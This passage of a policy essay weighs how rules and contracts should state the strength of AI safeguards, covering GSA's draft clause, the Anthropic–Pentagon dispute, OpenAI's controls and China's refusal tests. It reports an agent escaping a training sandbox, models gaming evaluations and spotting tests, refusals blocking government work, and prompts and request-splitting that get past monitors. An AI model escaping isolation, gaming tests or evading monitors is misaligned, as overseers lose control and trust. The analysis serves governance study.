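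The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contains three kinds of term.

| | Data protection | Model conduct | Limits on the supplier's restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Keep government data separate, in agreed places and out of training; delete it at the end | Be truthful and politically neutral; summarise the steps behind an answer | Allow any lawful government use; no refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies" |
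| Open-ended wording | "reasonable" safeguards, "adequate" defence in depth | "commercial efforts" | "discretionary" |
| How the government could check | Access logs, records of processing, written proof of deletion | Its own tests on the live system | Using the system and seeing what it refuses |
| Could training the model alone meet it? | No | Largely | No, if a filter or usage policy still blocks lawful work |

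The draft's data terms are its firmest. Suppliers must keep their staff from reading government data except where strictly necessary, and must log and justify each exception. They must report a suspected security incident within 72 hours and preserve the relevant records for at least 90 days. They must also protect government data from "loss, damage, destruction", which would arguably cover an AI agent's deletion of government files. But the draft requires only "reasonable" safeguards against such losses, so a supplier could argue that training the agent well was enough.

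The duty on model conduct is weak, because it requires only "commercial efforts" from the supplier. Checking is much better than under M-26-04, because the government could run its own tests on the live system at any time and keep the questions secret, so a supplier couldn't train its model to pass them. If the tests found a problem, the government could suspend use until the supplier fixed it. If the government terminated the contract because the supplier had broken the neutrality and truthfulness principles, the supplier would owe reasonable decommissioning costs.

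The draft sets no pass mark for these tests, but a buyer that writes the test and controls the payments has less need for a pass mark than a regulator does.

The rule against refusals would have affected some safeguards more than others. GSA added that the rule did not require a supplier to retrain its model or alter its weights. A supplier with a filter that blocked some lawful analysis would have had to switch the filter off, but it could have argued that a refusal trained into the model could stay. On that reading, the rule would have removed the technical safeguard and kept the behavioural one, which is less reliable. GSA clearly saw some value in guardrails, because it would also have required the supplier to tell the government within seven days of any change that weakened the system's "safety guardrails" in a way that affected lawful use.

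Individual agencies could have softened the rule, because the draft lets an agency and a supplier renegotiate the paragraph that contains it for a particular order. They can also renegotiate most of the data terms, but not the neutrality principles.

In *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, told GSA that the draft had "several serious deficiencies" and would undermine its own aims. The June version is narrower. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that the clause's new title refers only to data within large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the licence for "any lawful Government purpose", capped the decommissioning costs, and gave suppliers written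 notice and a chance to fix problems before losing a contract for cause.

### The EU's model clauses

European public bodies can use voluntary model contractual clauses when buying AI. Experts working with the European Commission updated the clauses in 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for other systems. The high-risk version turns the AI Act's requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness into promises that the supplier makes to the buyer, and it keeps much of their open-ended wording.

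The difference lies in the annexes, where the buyer and supplier write down details such as human oversight measures and the required accuracy. Suppose a city buys the hiring tool discussed earlier, which emails rejected applicants. The annex could require the mail system to block every rejection until a recruiter approves it. A version that relied on a system prompt would breach the contract, however a court later interpreted Article 14. The city could enforce this requirement immediately, whereas the Act's requirements for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027. If the city only copied the Act's wording into the annex, the requirements would be enforceable earlier but no more specific.

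The European clauses are meant largely to protect people the system affects, such as job applicants. GSA's draft mainly protects the government's data and its freedom to use what it has bought. Both let the buyer check the supplier, but neither protects anyone if the buyer wants fewer safeguards.

### Anthropic's two conditions

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic that autumn to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

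Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to using Claude for autonomous warfare because he said it was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

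Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February, he told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

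Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

The two disputed restrictions were weak safeguards. The court found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic couldn't enforce by technical means. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report. Claude's training might have made it refuse some tasks, but nobody in the case relied on that to enforce the restrictions.

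The Pentagon feared a stronger limit than this. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials in a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which he described as an "approval role" in military operations. A commander can see such a requirement as a veto even if the supplier sees its offer of exceptions as flexibility. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

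### Two courts and two statutes

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties.

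Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority also rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

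The two courts therefore interpreted different definitions, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they disagreed about the government's motive and gave different weight to some of the same facts. The appeals majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Judge Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

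On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

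### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and published excerpts. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes, the phrase Anthropic had refused. It also limits surveillance and autonomous weapons uses, and within days OpenAI strengthened the surveillance wording to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

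OpenAI's clause on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's condition. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's condition would have applied even to lawful autonomous warfare.

OpenAI also announced controls that it would operate itself. The models would run only in the cloud, not on military devices. OpenAI would keep control of its safety systems, including classifiers, and staff with security clearances would stay involved.

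| Limit | What it rests on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two conditions | Contract wording | A user who breaks the promise unseen |
| Refusals trained into Claude Gov | Behavioural safeguard | A prompt that gets around the training |
| Risk scores in Claude Gov | Monitoring that Anthropic couldn't see | Nobody acting on a high score |
| OpenAI's limits on surveillance and weapons | Contract wording | A use that the Pentagon's lawyers consider permitted |
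| OpenAI's cloud-only deployment | Technical enforcement | A weapon that takes orders from the cloud over a network |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Technical enforcement where they block, monitoring where they only report | Requests the classifiers miss, or that look harmless one at a time |
| OpenAI's cleared staff | Monitoring, unless they can stop a use | Too many requests to read |

Under these terms, OpenAI had weaker promises from its customer than Anthropic wanted, but stronger means of enforcing them. Cloud-only deployment would prevent a model from operating a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone that is connected. Surveillance is harder for classifiers to detect, because a request to summarise one person's purchases looks much the same whether an analyst makes it once or a program makes it 100,000 times.

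Amodei dismissed these controls as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, since he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the government's business. But outsiders can't assess the controls much better, because the published excerpts don't specify what the classifiers must block or how often they may fail.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

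The meaning of OpenAI's weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, mainly Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The directive requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not require a person to approve each shot. American officials told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the word "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the judgment comes when an officer switches the system on. A drone that searches for vehicles over several hours leaves time for a person to look at each target.

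A review by senior officials is meant to give the phrase a concrete meaning. The officials must approve most weapons that could select and attack targets without further human action, first before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that the design allows the required judgment, that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stops or asks an operator if it can't finish within the time and area the commander intended. These checks are demanding, and the last one requires a limit on how the weapon operates. But the directive doesn't set a maximum rate of mistaken attacks, the officials all belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

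The directive also leaves out systems that propose targets to a person who gives the order to fire, a use that suits language models well. A weapon used this way is not autonomous and generally doesn't need the senior review. An officer who receives 60 proposals an hour has one minute for each. Like the recruiter with 300 rejections to approve, that officer is formally in control but may add very little judgment.

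OpenAI's excerpts cite the 2023 directive by date, and the company says later policy changes won't loosen the contract. That would stop the Pentagon from widening the permitted uses by rewriting the directive, but it wouldn't make the existing phrase more exact.

### When a supplier's control counts as a risk

A technical limit that the supplier operates is stronger than a promise by the user, because the limit still works if the user changes its mind. The Pentagon objected to it for the same reason. According to the appeals majority, a supplier's ability to shape its model can itself be a supply-chain risk, however good the supplier's intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

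The argument for this view is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know in advance what it will do, and that a well-meant refusal can do as much harm as sabotage. In the memo behind the designations, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a company may decline the government's business but creates uncertainty if it accepts the business and reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad.

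Anthropic replied that it could not do what the Pentagon feared, and Judge Lin found this undisputed. A deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it to alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The appeals majority answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). It also accepted that checking every possible use of Claude by every main contractor would have been slow and uncertain, so the Pentagon could break with Anthropic entirely.

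The answer about new versions is true, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it refused a contract term. At the hearing described in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), its lawyer argued that the government had an ordinary remedy for that, which was not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

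In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the statute's verbs as aimed at deception and subversion, such as hidden code from a hostile state. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects that the ruling treats open licensing terms like hostile acts.

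The word "able" matters for safeguards because a supplier can enforce limits if it runs a filter in its own cloud, but not if it can only ask its customer to keep a promise. By that logic, OpenAI's arrangement could pose more of a supply-chain risk than Anthropic's did, since OpenAI kept more control over models in use. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's controls anyway, presumably because OpenAI had agreed to all lawful purposes and so seemed unlikely to use the controls against the military's wishes. That could change if a classifier blocked an operation the Pentagon considered lawful.

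The ruling gives a supplier a reason to keep its limits weak, or to build only those its customer already wants, though it doesn't require the Pentagon to exclude anyone or forbid supplier-run safeguards. The two sides could avoid part of the problem by giving control of the limits to someone else, such as an inspector inside the Pentagon but outside the chain of command, so that neither the supplier nor the commander could lift a limit alone. The Pentagon would still have to accept some limit beyond the law, which it was unwilling to do in February 2026.

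## Whether rules should state how strong a safeguard must be

China's requirements for chatbots are among the few laws, policies and contracts discussed so far that put a number on how well a safeguard must work. In February 2024 TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, known as TC260-003. A national standard with the same main figures, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The national standard is formally voluntary, but companies generally have to register a public chatbot with the government before launch, and the standard describes the safety assessment that goes with the application.

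### China's 95% refusal rate

| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords that signal forbidden content | 10,000 | None | None |
| Questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

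Without the last row, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusals. The questions a model should refuse cover 17 risks, mostly political content and discrimination. These risks include inciting people to overthrow the state as well as promoting terrorism, so a high score partly measures how well a model censors. The same method would work for questions about weapons.

A company that tests all 500 questions needs at least 475 refusals, so its model may answer up to 25. A model that refuses 94% of such questions in the long run would still pass about one time in five by luck. If the company could make five attempts, each with a fresh set of 500 questions, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. With the minimum sample of 300, a model that refuses only 93% would pass about one time in ten.

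An overall refusal rate can also hide a serious gap. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 17 risks. A model that answered all 20 questions on terrorism and refused the other 480 would score 96% and pass.

A pass is reasonable evidence that the model refuses most questions like those in the bank. It is much weaker evidence of enforcement strength, because a determined user will keep trying after a refusal. Also, if users asked a million forbidden questions, a 5% failure rate would mean 50,000 answers, which might be tolerable for insults but not for help with a nerve agent.

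The bigger problem is that the company writes the questions and may carry out the assessment itself. It can choose easy questions, or train the model on those in its bank. A model trained that way might refuse all 500 and still answer half of the questions written by someone outside the company. Government testing can correct for this. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) reported that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models as part of the review.

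Companies can choose how to meet the 95% figure, since either refusal training or a filter can produce a refusal. But the keyword list is a specific measure, and it is probably the easiest part to satisfy without making anyone safer. A company could reach 10,000 keywords by adding spelling variants, and a list catches only the words somebody thought to include.

### The case for naming a control or a number

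When a rule requires "appropriate" safeguards, the company that pays for them is also the first to decide what "appropriate" means. An authority that disagrees has to show that the company's interpretation was wrong. If two interpretations are plausible, the company can usually keep to the cheaper one.

Competition makes this worse, because a rival that decided "appropriate" didn't include monitoring like OpenAI's could spend the computing power on a better product. If the law explicitly required this monitoring, both companies would have to spend computing power on it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to hold back unsafe models regardless of what its competitors did. Even a company that wants strong safeguards may therefore prefer a rule that binds everyone.

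Naming a control also lets more people check whether a company complies. If a rule bans live database credentials from an agent's session, a customer, an auditor or a junior engineer can find out whether the company has broken it. Under a rule that requires "adequate" safeguards, the same engineer could suspect a violation but would have a hard time convincing a regulator, or even persuading a lawyer to take the case.

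A rule can specify a kind of safeguard or a level of strength. The kind is easier to check, but the strength is closer to what the public needs to know. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a company has a filter. Measuring how often skilled people get past it may take weeks, and the result may change when the company updates the model.

### The case against

Passwords show how a named measure can become outdated. In 2004 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance that led many organisations to demand special characters and regular password changes. People responded by adding an exclamation mark at the end, or by changing a 1 to a 2 every few months. In 2017 NIST advised against both requirements, but many workplaces kept them for years because their own rules still required them.

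AI safeguards change faster than password security does. A law written in 2023 might well have required a person to approve every action an agent takes. By August 2026 Anthropic had reported that its classifier did at least as well as human approval on every measure it tested, so a company following that law would have had to keep what may be the weaker control. Bengio and colleagues (2026) call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

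Rules that name specific measures also encourage box-ticking, as with the padded keyword list. If a rule instead sets a pass mark of 95%, a company that could reach 99.9% gets no legal credit for doing so, and its managers may spend the money elsewhere. Lawmakers also tend to pick figures that existing companies can already meet.

These objections apply to some exact rules more than others. A list of approved products goes out of date quickly, but a ranking such as the one in the AI Act's article on risk management, which puts design changes before warnings, can last for decades. A rule that requires a result also goes out of date more slowly than one that requires a method, since a company can change its method as often as it likes.

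### What it costs to be exact

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to weigh these arguments. Kaplow classifies laws by when their requirements are decided. A rule sets them before people act, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard, in this legal sense, leaves them open until afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was "excessive".

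A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because officials have to find the right answer in advance. But a standard takes more work to apply, because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what a court would decide, often with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to decide it. The better choice depends largely on how often the same question comes up.

Suppose officials had to spend $20 million to work out how reliable the approval step in a hiring tool should be, and each dispute over the word "appropriate" cost $2 million. The exact rule would pay for itself after ten disputes. The case for an exact rule is strong in this case because thousands of companies could sell such tools and face much the same question.

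The most capable models are different because few companies build them and each new model may raise dangers that nobody has studied. Officials could spend the $20 million setting a figure that applied to only four models before it went out of date. In that case, Kaplow's reasoning points towards a standard.

But the comparison assumes that a judgement made after a company has acted is still useful. People do obey standards in advance if they expect a court to enforce them, but California's largest fine under SB 53 is tiny compared with the disasters the law is meant to prevent. A company that guesses wrong about what "appropriate" means may cause harm that no penalty can undo. For such dangers, it is worth putting more effort into defining the word beforehand, even for a handful of companies.

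Kaplow also points out that a rule doesn't have to be simple. A speed limit can vary with the weather and the type of vehicle. An AI rule could likewise require a stronger filter for a model that can help design a pathogen than for one that can only summarise textbooks. The objection that exact rules treat everyone alike therefore applies only to badly written ones. A standard can also gradually turn into a rule as courts decide cases. If a court held that a hiring tool may not skip human review as often as once in 500 rejections, the next company would have a figure to work with. But this requires cases, and most of the laws and commitments on AI safeguards have produced none.

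### Whether technical enforcement is always stronger

Requiring a particular kind of safeguard by law makes sense only if that kind is stronger than the alternatives. Withholding the permission a model needs to take a single action is a stronger safeguard against that action, but there is much less evidence for broader claims.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between uses. Developers release new models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. They describe all current techniques as flawed but conclude that layering them can give much stronger protection. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, complains of "limited quantitative benchmarks"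 in his foreword to the 2026 report. Lawmakers would need such benchmarks to set a minimum strength for safeguards.

The 2026 report adds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models exploit loopholes in evaluations and more often distinguish tests from real use. This weakens the evidence for behavioural safeguards, but not for withholding a permission from the model, which works whether or not the model recognises a test.

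Downloadable models make it harder for the law to favour technical enforcement, because users can leave out the filters. Safeguards inside the model vary in how well they work. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small amount of further training can undo attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, while removing the material before training seems to hold up better. It may also do more to prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. A law that required "controls outside the model" would not cover removing material before training, the most promising safeguard for these models.

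OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the strongest evidence against relying on containment alone. In November, 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI had concluded from the Hugging Face breach that isolation alone could not contain its highly capable models. OpenAI also concluded that, given the current state of research, it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It therefore combines alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring, so that if one fails, another may limit the damage.

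OpenAI changes which safeguards it relies on most as a model moves towards release. During research, when it knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now puts three boundaries between a model in training and the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to get through them. Once employees start using the model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a big change in risk, and from that point it depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

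A law requiring powerful models to be isolated would thus suit the first stage but make the second impossible. A lawmaker who wanted to require isolation would have to specify the stage it applies to and what the models must be isolated from.

The agent that got online from a training sandbox in September tested several of these layers. Monitoring detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks. Monitoring made up for a gap in the isolation, but far too slowly to have stopped a quick attack.

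OpenAI is describing its own failures here, and a company may prefer to blame an unusually capable model rather than a poorly configured network. But even if the cause was an ordinary configuration mistake, the conclusion about the law would be the same. A company can satisfy a rule that requires a sandbox with one that has a hole in it.

Requiring several layers of safeguards would help, but setting a minimum number isn't enough. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 20 would together miss only one in 400 if they failed independently, but they may still miss one in 20 if they have the same weakness. A rule would have to require evidence that the layers fail for different reasons, which is harder to check than how many there are.

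### Results that outsiders test

A regulator could keep China's precision without its main weakness by setting the required result and having somebody else write the test. It would specify the attacker, as the EU's Code already does for theft of model weights, and what that attacker must not achieve. For example, the rule might require that five experienced testers with 400 hours between them fail to get a complete set of instructions for a biological weapon. The company could use any safeguards it liked, including refusal training alone if that passed the test.

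The company shouldn't see the questions beforehand, and the regulator would have to replace them regularly. The testers would also need to attack the product that customers use, with its real filters and settings. Even then, a pass would show only that this team failed in 400 hours. A larger team, or the same team with a better model to help it, might succeed. The regulator would have to repeat the test as attackers improved, which takes money and skilled testers who don't depend on the companies for future work.

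### A default with a way out

An equivalence clause, such as the one in the Code's security chapter, names a measure but gives companies some freedom to replace it. In Kaplow's terms, the clause works as a rule for companies that want certainty, such as a small developer that uses the named measure, and as a standard for those willing to pay to justify a replacement, such as a large developer with a better idea.

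A vague objective makes the clause weak, as with the Code's wording on sandboxes. If the objective is to withstand a particular attack, the company can run the same test on the old and new measures and compare the results. Requiring the company to prove equivalence before it switches gives it a reason to make that comparison carefully. If it can switch first and explain later, it may interpret the evidence to justify a decision it has already made.

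### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines whether safety cases, like the ones Google DeepMind writes for its own models, could work for frontier AI more generally. The approach comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, by which it means that they don't pose unacceptable risk. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) adds that the method could support the promises companies made in Seoul, but lists open questions about how to do this.

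A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model won't give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The developer breaks the claim into parts that together would make it true. The model might refuse most requests, a filter might stop most of the answers that get through, and staff might close the accounts of people who keep trying. The developer has to give evidence for each part and state any assumptions, such as that the filter runs on all traffic. A reader can then see which part the claim depends on most and what would happen if that part failed.

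This suits a technology that changes quickly, because the argument can include a safeguard nobody had thought of when the law was written. It also makes weak safeguards harder to disguise than a list does, because a company relying entirely on refusal training would have to say so and defend that choice.

The danger is that a company writes a persuasive document about a system it has already decided to use. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and described the work on it as a tick-box exercise, because the people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

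Britain has stricter rules for offshore oil. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, the law changed so that an operator must submit a safety case for each installation and can't run it until the regulator accepts the case. The regulator can still judge a case badly, but it reads the case critically and, unlike the company, hasn't already decided to drill.

OpenAI, which has called for structured safety documentation in frontier training, treats a true safety case as an aspiration for now. It reasons that each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety arguments for aircraft or reactors. This is a fair description, and any regulator who has to judge a safety case faces the same difficulty.

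### Grades of strength and grades of checking

Industrial safety engineers already grade protective systems by how often they may fail. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for systems that act only in an emergency, such as an automatic shut-off valve in a chemical plant. A system at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when the plant needs it, while one at the highest must fail less than once in 10,000 times. Engineers first estimate the danger, which determines the required level, and then choose equipment that meets it.

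An AI rule could use the same idea to require, for example, that safeguards against help with biological weapons fail less than once in 1,000 serious attempts. But the figures for valves come from long experience of parts that wear out at fairly steady rates, while an AI safeguard can fail because someone has studied it and found its weak point. For software faults, IEC 61508 doesn't set a failure rate in the same way, and mostly requires more careful development and testing at the higher levels. A single number for an AI filter would look more exact than it was unless the rule also specified who was making the attempts.

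Audits can also be graded by how much the auditor does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. With grades like these, the public would know how much to trust a clean report. The Illinois audits will all have the same name, whether the auditor reads a policy or spends a month trying to get past the filter.

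However, a safeguard can earn a high grade for how thoroughly it was checked and still be weak. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a fairly high grade under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer security, but still needed urgent security fixes afterwards. The evaluators had confirmed only that the product met its stated security claims against an attacker of modest ability, and many buyers probably assumed the grade meant more than that. A useful certificate for an AI safeguard would need two grades, one for the safeguard's strength and one for how thoroughly it was checked.

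### Who would judge adequacy under the 2026 proposals

By the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the US government for binding rules. OpenAI's June proposal called for a federal law to replace state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal specified this replacement far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. "Most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built," it concludes, and policymakers would have to do much of the building. A company could therefore gain relief from state law before anyone had worked out how to judge its safeguards.

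Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, alongside an essay by Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework is more direct about who would judge. Qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that the framework would go further than President Trump's executive order because testing would be mandatory.

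"Unacceptable" is as open-ended as "appropriate", but an official would interpret it before the release, using test results from outside the company, instead of a court interpreting it after an accident. That is a large improvement even without a number in the law.

Amodei models the agency on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised how the FAA had supervised that arrangement. An AI agency would face even more pressure to delegate, since most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them.

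In October, a draft bill based on Anthropic's ideas leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, a proposed federal law, that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure Anthropic's version would be better than no federal law, because it would override so much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked what it might look like, and left out some ideas that Anthropic would like in law.

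The dispute is partly about how negotiations work. Mowshowitz thinks a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for, whatever else it may want. For safeguards, the harm from settling too low depends on what the federal law replaces. If a federal law overrode Illinois's yearly audits without providing an assessor at least as independent, companies would face less scrutiny than they do under current state laws.

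In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The last two are about how fast models advance, so they could give safeguards time to catch up, but they don't specify how strong the safeguards should be. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, bear more directly on strength because they could notice problems that an outside test would miss. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, and a tester attacking the public product could have rated those filters excellent the whole time.

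If an evaluator finds such a gap, someone still needs the power to make the company fix it. Congress hasn't given anyone that power, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats, who have shown more interest in such legislation, take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

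OpenAI has also moved towards public evaluation, calling in the second part of its proposal for stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. It suggests agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. This is a sensible answer to the worry that rules will become outdated, if the revisions happen.

In the latest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits, raise them over time, and have to show adequate safeguards to pass each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later,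 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Even a perfect measure would determine only when a company has to show its safeguards. Someone would still have to judge whether they are "adequate", and perplexity can't help with that. If each lab judged its own safeguards, the agreement would add little to the Seoul commitments, under which companies already decide whether they have reduced their risks enough. Rival labs would know what to look for, but they would also profit from holding back a competitor. A public agency would be judging neither its own safeguards nor a competitor's, but it would need to hire people who can attack a safeguard and recognise a weak one.
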